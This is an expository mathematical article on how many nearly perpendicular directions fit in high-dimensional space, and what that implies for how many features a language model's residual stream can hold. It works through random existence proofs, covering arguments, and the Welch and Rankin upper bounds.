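# Almost-orthogonal vectors in high dimensions and the number of features a neural network can hold

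## What is counted, and why it matters for language models

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can all be perpendicular to one another, which means two in a plane and three in ordinary space. If the angles between them can be a few degrees off perpendicular, the number of directions that fit can grow exponentially with d in high dimensions. Mathematicians have studied such questions since at least the 1950s, in coding theory and the study of sphere packing.

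More recently, the count has come to matter to people who study language models. These models represent a piece of text as a list of a few hundred to several thousand numbers. Many researchers think the model represents far more properties of the text than the list has entries, each along its own direction. If they are right, the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in the space seems to limit how many properties the model can represent. How accurate this limit is depends on how many of the properties are present at once and how the model reads them.

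### Overlap and coherence

A unit vector is an arrow of length 1, so unit vectors differ only in direction. The inner product of two unit vectors, here called their overlap, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. An overlap between −0.1 and 0.1 means an angle between about 84 and 96 degrees. An overlap between −0.01 and 0.01 means an angle within about 0.6 degrees of 90.

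The coherence μ of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them. The tolerance ε is the largest absolute overlap allowed. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, asks how many unit vectors fit in d dimensions if every pair must overlap by at most ε in absolute value.

In the plane, N lines have the lowest coherence when they are evenly spaced, 180/N degrees apart, and the coherence is then the cosine of that angle. It is 0 for two lines, 0.5 for three, and 0.87 for six. A third dimension allows lower coherence for the same number of lines. The four long diagonals of a cube have coherence 1/3, and the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron have coherence 0.45, about half the lowest value for six lines in the plane.

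In any dimension d, d + 1 arrows can be arranged so that every pair overlaps by exactly −1/d. Three arrows at 120 degrees in the plane overlap by −1/2, and the four arrows from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners overlap by −1/3. In 768 dimensions, 769 directions can therefore fit with an overlap of about −0.0013 between each pair, which is close to zero.

The same question can be stated in terms of matrices. The Gram matrix is the table of all pairwise overlaps, with N rows and N columns. Its diagonal entries are 1, and because the vectors live in d dimensions, it has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are linearly independent. If the vectors were all perpendicular, every entry off the diagonal would be 0 and the matrix would be the identity. Asking how many almost-orthogonal vectors fit is therefore the same as asking how large an identity matrix can be approximated,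 to within ε in each entry, by a matrix of rank at most d.

### Lines and points

A spherical code is a set of points on the unit sphere whose pairwise angles all stay above a given angle. This differs from a set of nearly perpendicular vectors, although sources often treat the two as interchangeable. A minimum angle limits the overlap only from above, so two points of a spherical code may have an overlap of −0.9 or sit at opposite poles. The definition of coherence rules this out by using the absolute value of the overlap. Because the absolute value is the same for a vector and its reverse, the definition counts lines through the origin.

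Any set of N lines gives 2N points, the two ends of each line. *Optimal antipodal spherical codes in the space of spherical harmonics* (2020) lists 240 points in 35 dimensions, arranged in opposite pairs, with an overlap of at most 1/7 between points that are not opposite. These pairs give 120 nearly perpendicular lines.

Going the other way is harder, because the points of a spherical code need not come in opposite pairs. In three dimensions with a tolerance of 1/3, only four lines fit, the diagonals of a cube, and they give eight points, but a spherical code can have nine. Three of these lie on the equator, 120 degrees apart. Three more lie at about 48 degrees north and three at about 48 degrees south, at the longitudes halfway between the equatorial ones. No two points overlap by more than 1/3.

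Whether to count lines or points depends on what a neural network does with negative signals. If the network keeps negative values, an error of −0.3 is as bad as an error of 0.3, so lines are the right count. If it cuts off negative values, as many networks do, a negative overlap may do no harm, and points are the more suitable count.

### Features as directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector of d numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in, and d stays the same throughout. This running vector is called the residual stream, and d is its width. Luisto lists widths of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for Mistral 7B, 12,288 for GPT-3 and 18,432 for PaLM. Developers have not disclosed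 the widths of GPT-4 and some other models.

Guha (2026) points out in *Representational Capacity* that a typical vocabulary has 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, while model widths range from 768 to 8,192, so the token vectors alone far outnumber the dimensions. Everything else the model represents has to share the same space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network is taken to represent along one direction, such as the text being a question or being about dogs. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of most of this vocabulary, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

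Given N features, write w₁, …, w_N for their directions and x₁, …, x_N for their values on some input. The activation vector h is then a weighted sum:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N

On any one input, most of the values are zero, and k is the number of nonzero values. Each xᵢ may be a complicated function of the text. Only the last step, from values to vector, has to be linear.

This idea about trained networks is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues support it with the old finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Some features are exceptions because they need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) examines these and calculates that exponentially many of them could fit too.

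The directions need not line up with the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues note that the coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing, because rotating the space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it leaves the model's computation unchanged. A rotation also preserves every overlap between directions. The count therefore concerns directions and the angles between them, and gives little information about whether a single coordinate has a clear meaning.

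If N is larger than d, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, which is the false signal that other active features add when one feature is read.

### One reading, worked through

The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ. For unit vectors this gives

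⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + the sum of xⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ over all j ≠ i

The first term is the desired value, and the other terms are interference. This kind of readout, which uses one fixed inner product per feature, is linear.

Now take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). Every pair overlaps by −1/2, so the reading of the first feature is x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2, and the other two readings have the same form.

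| True values | Activation h | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |
| 1/2, 1, 0 | (0, √3/2) | 0, 3/4, −3/4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the two false readings are both negative. A ReLU, the common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them, so two dimensions can represent any one of the three features exactly. With two active, each lowers the other's reading. In the second row of values both come out at half strength, and in the third the weaker one disappears. With all three equally active, h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active.

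*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example using colours. The three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) then map to the same point of the plane, so no decoder can tell them apart. But if at most two of the colours can be present at once, every point corresponds to exactly one mixture. So in the third row of the table, the lost feature is still in h, and a decoder designed for this restriction could recover it, although the plain inner product does not, even when followed by a ReLU.

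### The claim and the lemma

Elhage and colleagues gave two mathematical reasons why superposition might be common in real networks. One was compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. The other was that a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular vectors but exponentially many "almost orthogonal" ones. A network whose features are rarely active together could tolerate a little interference and so store far more features than it has dimensions. They referred readers to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the geometry.

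The claim has since become standard. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, with the sensible caveat that related features may overlap for good reason. Guha describes the superposition hypothesis as based on the lemma.

The lemma is about distances. For any N points in any number of dimensions, if d is larger than 8 ln(N)/δ², some linear map carries the points into d dimensions and multiplies every squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. (The constant 8 varies between textbooks.) Lecture notes from NTUA, the technical university in Athens, work out the special case of perpendicular vectors. When the map is applied to N perpendicular unit vectors in N dimensions, their lengths stay close to 1 and the distances between them stay close to √2, so by the law of cosines the angles stay close to 90 degrees. If these lengths and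 distances change by at most one percent, every angle stays between 87 and 93 degrees.

This argument proves that exponentially many directions exist, but it greatly underestimates how many. Luisto applied it at d = 768 with a tolerance of 1/3 and got 13 vectors, although the coordinate axes alone supply 768. Even 13 is too high, because his inequality requires a distortion of 1/7 for an overlap of 1/3, and he rounded this to 1/6. Without the rounding, the argument gives 6.

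Using the lemma is an indirect way to get this count, because it preserves the distances within an arbitrary set of points, which is much more than the count requires. A more direct method is to choose vectors whose coordinates are random signs and bound the probability that some pair overlaps too much. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) does this in a few lines, and its formula gives about 750,000 vectors for the same width and tolerance.

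A tolerance of 1/3 is lax, however, and describing the growth as "exponential" obscures how much the number of vectors depends on the tolerance, ε. In the known results, the exponent is roughly ε²d, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. At d = 768, ε²d is 85 for a tolerance of 1/3, 7.7 for 0.1 and 0.08 for 0.01. Exponential growth in d describes what happens as d increases with ε fixed, so it may guarantee nothing for a particular width and a strict tolerance.

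### Fitting, using and reading back

Discussions of how many features a model can hold often confuse three questions. The first is how many directions fit at a given tolerance, which is pure geometry. The second is how many directions a trained model actually uses, which can be found only by measurement because training need not use all the directions that fit. The third is how many features the model can read back from a single activation vector. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven different quantities that the literature discusses as capacity.

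The triangle's three directions are as well spread as three directions in a plane can be, yet one combination of them adds up to zero, so good spacing does not guarantee that features can be read back. Conversely, features whose directions overlap can sometimes be read back perfectly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the example of a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. A linear readout recovers both because it reads "cat" along a different direction, one perpendicular to "happy". The paper calls the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma only "suggestive" about storage, and it separates the claim that features enter the activation linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. The number of features active at once matters a great deal to the second claim but hardly at all to the first.

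Even the geometric question has different answers for different N. Up to N = d, the vectors need not overlap. Just beyond d, the overlaps can be tiny, as the pattern with −1/d shows. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (Bukh and Cox, 2018) studies sets only slightly larger than the dimension. From there up to about d²/2 vectors, the coherence can stay near 1/√d in favourable dimensions. At a width of 768, 1/√d is 0.036. Past about d²/2, the coherence has to rise above 1/√d, and N can grow exponentially with d only if the tolerance stays fixed as d increases.

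Language models may not need the exponential range. At a width of 4,096, d²/2 is 8.4 million, so a model of that size could in principle hold several million features within the quadratic range.

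## Existence proofs: random directions

The easiest way to get many nearly perpendicular directions is to pick them at random. In a few thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost always within a couple of degrees of perpendicular, and short arguments use this fact to guarantee a value of N. The arguments differ in how they treat the rare pairs that overlap too much. In 4,096 dimensions, at a tolerance of 0.1, this difference raises the guaranteed N from 28,000 to hundreds of millions.

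### Concentration on the sphere

Suppose a fixed unit vector points north. Its overlap with any other unit vector is that vector's height t above the equator, which runs from −1 at the south pole to 1 at the north pole. The unit vectors at height t form a sphere of radius √(1 − t²), whose area is proportional to the radius raised to the power d − 2. At height 0.1 the radius is about 0.995, only half a percent less than at the equator, but the area is about 0.02 times the equator's for d = 768 and about one billionth of it for d = 4,096.

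Almost all the area of a high-dimensional sphere therefore lies in a thin band around the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. The choice of north was arbitrary, so the same is true for any other equator.

The exact distribution is simple. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle θ between two independent random unit vectors, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). Substituting t = cos θ gives the density of the overlap:

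density of t ∝ (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2)

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every overlap between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In four dimensions the density is a semicircle. As d grows, the density narrows and approaches a bell curve. Cai and colleagues found that the angle, suitably rescaled, is very close to normally distributed from about five dimensions on.

Substituting u = t² gives a density proportional to u^(−1/2)(1 − u)^((d−3)/2) on the interval from 0 to 1. This is the Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2, and its mean is 1/d. The mean also follows without calculus, because the squares of a random unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average.

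A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.016 at d = 4,096. About two thirds of random pairs overlap by less than this, and 95 percent overlap by less than twice as much, which at d = 4,096 means they are within 1.8 degrees of perpendicular.

Overlaps above a fixed size quickly become rare as the dimension grows. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than 0.1 in absolute value is 90 percent in three dimensions, 32 percent in 100 and about 0.55 percent in 768. In 4,096 dimensions it is about one in seven billion.

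Existence proofs usually replace the exact probability with a simpler bound:

P(|overlap| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

The bound follows from the area of a spherical cap, the set of unit vectors whose overlap with north is at least ε. Joining every point of the cap to the centre of the sphere produces a solid cone with a rounded end, and the cone's share of the unit ball's volume equals the cap's share of the sphere's area. If ε is at most about 0.7, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²) centred on the axis at height ε. A ball's volume is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the cap takes up at most (1 − ε²)^(d/2) of the sphere, which is at most exp(−dε²/2). The factor of 2 comes from including the matching cap around the south pole.

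Cai and colleagues prove a similar bound and use it to make precise the folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. For any constant c above 1, the angle between two random vectors is within √(c ln(d)/d) radians of a right angle with probability tending to 1 as d grows. This result covers only one pair, but in a set of N vectors, all N(N − 1)/2 pairs have to stay within the tolerance at once.

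### The union bound

Draw N random unit vectors and call a pair bad if it overlaps by more than ε. Each pair is bad with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2), so the expected number of bad pairs is less than

N² exp(−dε²/2)

If N is exp(dε²/4), this expression equals 1 and the expected number of bad pairs is below 1. Some draws must then contain no bad pairs, because otherwise the average would be at least 1. So there is a set of about exp(dε²/4) vectors with coherence at most ε. Adding the probabilities of all the ways to fail, regardless of how they depend on one another, is called a union bound.

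In the informal note *Random Superposition*, Edmonds (2024) applies this argument to neural networks. He draws each coordinate of a vector from a normal distribution and rescales the vector to length 1, which produces a uniformly random direction. He intends these directions as a baseline for those that Elhage and colleagues obtained by training, and leaves open how much better the trained ones perform.

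At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the union bound gives about 28,000 vectors. This count is conservative because the cap bound overstates the true probability of a bad pair about eighteenfold. With the exact probability, the expected number of bad pairs among 28,000 random vectors is about 0.055, so a single draw succeeds about 95 percent of the time. Checking a draw takes some 390 million inner products, which a computer can easily compute.

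The same bound holds for vectors whose coordinates are random signs. At d = 768 and a tolerance of 1/3, it gives about 1.8 billion vectors, far more than the 750,000 from the looser formula in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*.

### Deleting the bad pairs

The union bound requires a draw with no bad pairs. It is much easier to draw a set with a few bad pairs and then remove one vector from each.

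If we instead draw N = exp(dε²/2)/2 random vectors, the expected number of bad pairs is at most N² exp(−dε²/2) = N/2. If we then remove one vector from every bad pair, at least N/2 vectors remain on average, and no two of them overlap by more than ε. So a set of at least exp(dε²/2)/4 such vectors exists, which doubles the exponent from dε²/4 to dε²/2.

At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the starting set has about 390 million vectors, of which about 200 million are guaranteed to remain after deletion. Only about 11 million of the set's 77 quadrillion pairs are actually bad, so deletion would remove less than 3 percent of the vectors.

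Deletion raises the number of vectors allowed from about 1/√p to about 1/p, where p is the probability that one pair is bad. A random set of N vectors has about N²/2 pairs, and one bad pair spoils its coherence, so without deletion N²p must be around 1 or less. Deletion works as long as the average vector has no more than about one bad partner, which only requires Np to be around 1 or less.

A better proof could not close this gap for sets without deletion. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, worked out the coherence that random sets actually have. When ln N is small compared with d, the coherence of N random vectors is close to

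2√(ln(N)/d)

Solving for N gives exp(dε²/4), the same count as the union bound. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a coherence of 0.116. The deletion method guarantees a million directions with a coherence of at most 0.086. As N grows, the ratio of the two coherences approaches √2.

Cai and Jiang also covered sets that grow exponentially with d. If ln N is close to βd for a constant β, the coherence tends to √(1 − exp(−4β)), so a random set with coherence ε has β = −ln(1 − ε²)/4. Deletion with the exact cap area gives β = −ln(1 − ε²)/2, which is twice as large. The same factor of two appears in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026), which is about how many artificial faces, treated as points on a sphere, a face-recognition system could tell apart.

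### Covering the sphere

An older argument gives the larger exponent without randomness. Jenssen, Joos and Perkins credit it to Chabauty, Shannon and Wyner, who found versions of it in the 1950s and 1960s (*On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, 2018).

A set of N vectors is full if no other vector can be added without breaking the tolerance. Around each vector in a full set, and around its negative, we can draw a cap containing every point on the sphere whose inner product with the cap's centre is at least ε. These 2N caps must cover the whole sphere, because any uncovered point would be a vector that could still be added. If each cap covers a fraction s of the sphere, then 2Ns must be at least 1. So N is at least 1/(2s), which by the cap bound is at least exp(dε²/2)/2.

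Choosing the vectors takes surprisingly little care. Someone could add them one at a time, checking only that each new vector meets the tolerance with all the earlier ones, and would always be able to reach this number.

For spherical codes, which limit only positive overlaps, each point has one cap instead of two and the bound is 1/s. Jenssen and colleagues give the exact area of a cap and its approximate value for large d. In terms of the tolerance, the approximation is

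s ≈ (1 − ε²)^((d−1)/2) / (ε√(2πd))

At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the covering argument guarantees 390 million lines with the simple cap bound and about 7 billion with this more accurate area.

*Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) turns the step-by-step version into an algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly adds a vector with coordinates ±1/√d that overlaps by at most ε with every vector already chosen. A union bound over the chosen vectors proves that such a vector exists at each step. The paper sets the dimension to 4 ln(N)/ε², which allows exp(dε²/4) vectors, the same number as a union bound over all pairs. But each step has to avoid at most N − 1 earlier vectors, so the same argument allows about exp(dε²/2)/2 vectors.

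The algorithm uses no random numbers, but it is infeasible at small tolerances because it may have to search 2^d candidates. At a tolerance of 0.1, the paper's choice of d makes that roughly N^277 candidates. Drawing at random and then checking the result is far quicker.

### What the formulas give at real widths

The table compares the three guarantees at the widths of the smallest GPT-2 model, Mistral 7B and GPT-3. The values are rounded, and all of them use the simple cap bound.

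| Width d | Tolerance ε | dε² | Union bound | Deletion | Covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.1 | 7.7 | 7 | 12 | 23 |
| 768 | 0.2 | 31 | 2,200 | 1.2 million | 2.3 million |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 10 | 13 | 42 | 84 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 41 | 28,000 | 200 million | 390 million |
| 12,288 | 0.05 | 31 | 2,200 | 1.2 million | 2.3 million |

At d = 768 and a tolerance of 0.1, all three formulas give far fewer directions than the 768 perpendicular ones that the coordinate axes supply. Even with exact cap areas in place of the simple bound, the covering argument gives only about 180. The formulas also give fewer directions than the axes at d = 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.05.

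All three depend on the width and the tolerance only through dε², so halving the tolerance takes four times the width to compensate. This is why GPT-3's width at a tolerance of 0.05 gives the same counts as GPT-2's at 0.2. (The union bound's 2,200 is still well short of GPT-3's 12,288 axes.)

A typical overlap is 1/√d, so dε² is the square of the ratio of the tolerance ε to a typical overlap. When dε² is 1, the tolerance equals a typical overlap, and about a third of random pairs exceed it. At d = 768 and ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 2.8 typical overlaps, and about one pair in 180 exceeds it. At d = 4,096 with the same ε, the tolerance is 6.4 typical overlaps, and almost no pairs exceed it.

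Random directions are therefore useful only when dε² is well above 1. The union-bound count exceeds d, the number of axes, when dε² is greater than 4 ln d. At a tolerance of 0.1, this happens at a width of about 3,200. The covering count passes d at a width of about 1,600, or about 1,100 with exact areas. At a tolerance of 0.01, outnumbering the axes would take more than 200,000 dimensions, over ten times the width of PaLM.

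At small widths, the lower bound can fall below d, where it is uninformative because d orthogonal directions always exist. Random sets of moderate size can also have much higher coherence than the best sets of that size. By the formula of Cai and Jiang, 8.4 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.125, eight times the value of 1/√d that carefully structured sets can nearly reach.

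### Gains beyond the covering bound

For spherical codes, the covering bound went without improvement for more than six decades, according to *Exponential decay of intersection volume* (2021). Then Jenssen and colleagues raised it by a factor proportional to d. In terms of the tolerance, their factor is

d · ln((1 + ε)/√(1 + 2ε))

Their proof uses a random code, formed by scattering points over the sphere at some average density and keeping only the outcomes in which no two points are too close. It then considers a cap centred on a random spot on the sphere. Points outside the cap rule out parts of it and leave the rest open. If the open part tends to be small, the cap is often empty, so its centre is free to take another point. At a given scattering density, more free area means a larger expected code. If the open part tends to be large, the cap holds many points on average. In both cases,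 the expected size of the code must be above the covering bound.

*New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (Gil Fernández, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses a more direct analysis of the same random codes to improve the factor to (d/2) ln(1 + ε). The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It corresponds to a tolerance of 1/2, where the improvement is 3.44-fold. The improvement is larger at stricter tolerances, reaching about 11-fold at 0.1.

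Campos, Jenssen and colleagues (2023) seem to have achieved the largest gain so far, a factor of (d ln d)/2 at every fixed tolerance, in *A new lower bound for sphere packing*. They scatter a huge number of random points over the sphere, delete the small share that have too many close neighbours, and treat the rest as a graph in which an edge joins any two points that are too close. Any set of points with no edges between them is a spherical code.

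In a graph with n points and at most Δ edges at each point, choosing points one by one and discarding their neighbours always yields about n/Δ points, which reproduces the covering bound. Campos and colleagues prove that one can choose (n ln Δ)/Δ points with no two adjacent, if no two points in the graph share too many neighbours. They scatter points so densely that ln Δ, the factor by which this improves on the covering bound, is about (d ln d)/2.

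*Exponential decay of intersection volume* had also replaced the sphere with a finite set of points, which gave a short proof of the gain proportional to d. It noted that this approach seemed unable to reach the bound of Gil Fernández and colleagues. Two years later, a proof using a much denser set of points and a stronger graph theorem exceeded that bound.

If these formulas held exactly at d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, they would multiply the covering bound by about 17, 195 and 17,000 respectively. But they hold only in the limit as d tends to infinity at a fixed angle, so they guarantee nothing at any particular width. They also count points rather than lines.

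None of them changes the exponent. The factor (d ln d)/2 grows only slightly faster than d, while the covering bound grows exponentially, so the factor's share of ln N approaches zero as d increases. At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 17,000, which raises the bound about as much as adding 1,900 dimensions would.

The gain is larger for the related problem of packing equal balls in ordinary flat space. *Sphere Packings in Higher Dimension (after Boaz Klartag)* (Aubrun, 2026) explains Klartag's proof that the balls can fill at least a constant times d²/2^d of the space, a factor of order d² above the simple covering bound for this problem. The centres of the balls in Klartag's packings form a regular grid, called a lattice, and Jenssen and colleagues knew of no way to adapt the earlier lattice methods to kissing numbers. In both problems the best upper bounds remain exponentially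 larger than the best lower bounds.

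## Impossibility proofs: the Welch and Rankin bounds

An existence proof shows that some number of directions fit, while an upper bound gives a number that no arrangement can exceed. The simplest upper bounds follow from a little linear algebra. At tolerances below 1/√d, the typical overlap of two random directions, some sets of vectors reach these bounds exactly, but the bounds become weak soon above that value.

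### The total-overlap bound

The Gram matrix of N unit vectors in d dimensions has 1s on its diagonal, so its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is N. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, none of which is negative. The matrix has rank at most d, so at most d eigenvalues are positive, and these must add up to N.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of these numbers add up to at least N²/d, with equality only if there are d of them and each is N/d. In a symmetric matrix, the squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of the entries. The squared overlaps, including the overlap of each vector with itself, therefore add up to at least N²/d. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal gives the total-overlap bound:

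sum of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over all i ≠ j ≥ N(N − d)/d

The sum counts each pair twice, so for three arrows at 120 degrees in the plane, the left-hand side has six terms of 1/4. These add up to 1.5, which equals the right-hand side, so the arrows meet the bound exactly.

Tan (2016), in *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere*, interprets bounds of this kind as a comparison with random directions. If we include the overlap of each vector with itself, the average squared overlap in any set is at least 1/d, which is exactly the average for two independent, uniformly random directions.

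Leaving out the self-overlaps allows a slightly lower average, but the difference is tiny when N is much larger than d. For a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared overlap is 99.6 percent of the random value. A structured set can hardly reduce the average, so it can have much lower coherence than a random set only by making its overlaps more equal in size.

The sets that meet the total-overlap bound are the tight frames of unit vectors, a result that Shi and colleagues credit to Benedetto and Fickus and to Welch. This follows because the sum of the d by d outer products wᵢwᵢᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix. If all d eigenvalues of the sum equal N/d, the sum is N/d times the identity, which is the definition of a tight frame.

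The overlaps in a tight frame need not be equal. Five unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame in the plane, with absolute overlaps of 0.31 between neighbours and 0.81 between the others. A more extreme example is the set of 2d unit vectors that point both ways along each of the d axes. Its total overlap is 2d, the lowest possible for that many vectors, but its coherence is 1, because opposite vectors lie on the same line.

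This example also shows why bounds on overlap do not directly limit a network's loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Suppose each of the 2d vectors represents a nonnegative feature, and the network reads each feature with an inner product followed by a ReLU. Every reading is then exact unless two opposite features are active together. Shi and colleagues note that if each feature is active independently with probability p, both features in a given opposite pair are active with probability p². When p is small, the network can have the worst possible coherence and still make few errors. Total overlap determines the error only under special assumptions, such as uncorrelated features of equal variance and a linear readout along the features' own directions.

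### The Welch bound

There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors. Dividing the total-overlap bound by this number gives a lower limit on the average squared overlap. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so

μ ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which Welch published in 1974 together with a family of stronger versions for larger sets. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) describes its use in designing signals for communications and radar.

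A set attains the bound if and only if it is an equiangular tight frame, meaning a tight frame whose absolute overlaps are all equal. Examples include the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron and the 120 lines in 35 dimensions.

But six lines in the plane cannot meet the bound, which is 0.63 for them, because their lowest possible coherence is 0.87. According to *From Sidelnikov-Welch bounds to projection constants* (Deregowska and Lewandowska, 2026), an equiangular tight frame of real vectors has at most d(d + 1)/2 members, so in the plane it has at most three.

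To find how many vectors a tolerance ε allows, we can set μ to ε and solve for N. If dε² is less than 1, this gives

N ≤ d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²)

The table applies the formula to three model widths, rounding down.

| Width d | 1/√d | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 783 | 831 | 928 | 1,108 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 4,563 | 6,936 | 52,233 | no limit |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 17,736 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

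At strict tolerances, the limit is only slightly above the number of dimensions. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.01 allows at most 63 more directions than there are dimensions. The limit increases rapidly as ε approaches 1/√d, where the denominator 1 − dε² reaches zero. When ε is 1/√d or larger, the Welch bound sets no limit.

The Welch bound sets no limit once ε passes 1/√d, but this does not mean that exponentially many vectors fit. In 4,096 dimensions, 1/√d is about 0.016, while the simple covering bound guarantees more vectors than there are axes only once ε reaches about 0.066. Between these two values, the random arguments don't guarantee any more vectors than the axes already provide.

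### Ten thousand vectors in 100 dimensions

A popular demonstration of nearly perpendicular vectors exceeded the Welch limit by a factor of about 100. It appeared in an August 2024 video about language models from 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's mathematics series. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) is a written version of the lesson and includes a correction.

Sanderson started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and ran an optimization that nudged them towards being perpendicular. The resulting plot seemed to show that every angle was between 89 and 91 degrees. Angles in this range correspond to overlaps of at most cos 89°, or 0.01745. So dε² is 0.0305, and the Welch bound gives

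N ≤ 100 × 0.9997/0.9695 = 103.1

At most 103 vectors can therefore have all their angles in that range.

According to the correction, the cost function barely penalized overlaps near 1 or −1, so the optimization had pushed a few pairs to those extremes, at the edges of the plot. By the total-overlap bound, the squared overlaps of 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions add up to at least 990,000, counting each pair twice. If every angle were between 89 and 91 degrees, they would add up to at most about 30,000. To make up the difference, at least 480,000 pairs must have been outside that range.

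That is about 1 percent of the 50 million pairs, which is easy to miss on a histogram. A hundred copies of each of the 100 axes would produce a similar plot, with 99 percent of the pairs exactly perpendicular and the other 1 percent pointing the same way.

The true maximum in this example is 102, one fewer than the Welch bound allows. Bukh and Cox find the lowest possible coherence for some sets this close in size to the dimension d, namely those with d + 1, d + 2, d + 3, d + 7 or d + 23 vectors.

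To see why 103 vectors cannot fit, let G be their Gram matrix. Its rank is at most 100, so G maps some three-dimensional space of vectors to zero. Let P be the matrix that projects onto this space. Then GP is zero, and so is its trace. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so they contribute the trace of P, which is 3. The off-diagonal entries of G must therefore contribute −3, and each is at most μ in absolute value. So μ times the sum of the absolute values of P's off-diagonal entries is at least 3.

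Deregowska and Lewandowska review results on projection constants which imply that this sum is at most 103 × (1 + √5)/2 − 3, or about 163.7. The coherence is therefore at least 3/163.7 = 0.0183, which is above the allowed 0.01745.

In 100 dimensions, 102 unit vectors can fit with every angle between them within 0.86 degrees of 90. The vectors form three groups of 34, and each pair overlaps by −1/67 if both vectors are in the same group and by 1/67 otherwise. Such vectors exist because the Gram matrix with these entries has rank 100 and no negative eigenvalues.

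Sanderson and Sun maintain that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with d, but they acknowledge that 100 dimensions are too few for this to matter much at such a strict tolerance. They also cite estimates by a viewer, Nick Yoder, who found that "things don't get interesting" for the range from 89 to 91 degrees until there are more than 250,000 dimensions. The simple covering bound already guarantees more vectors than axes at about 79,000 dimensions.

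At 85 degrees, Yoder estimates that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions hold well over 40 billion vectors and probably more than 10¹⁷. The covering bound guarantees about 10²⁰. Widening the allowed range of angles by four degrees on each side therefore greatly increases the number of vectors that fit at the width of a real model.

### Rankin's bounds

Rankin's 1955 bounds concern how far apart points on a sphere can be, so they treat only positive overlaps as a problem. By the first bound, some pair among N unit vectors must have an overlap of at least −1/(N − 1). The proof uses the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, which cannot be negative. This squared length equals N plus the overlaps of all ordered pairs of different vectors, so those overlaps average at least −1/(N − 1). For N up to d + 1, the corners of a regular simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron, attain this value, so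 the result is called the simplex bound.

The second result, the orthoplex bound, is that among more than d + 1 vectors, some pair must have an overlap of at least zero. Vectors pointing both ways along each axis attain this bound for N up to 2d. The tips of the full set of 2d vectors are the corners of an orthoplex, which in three dimensions is an octahedron.

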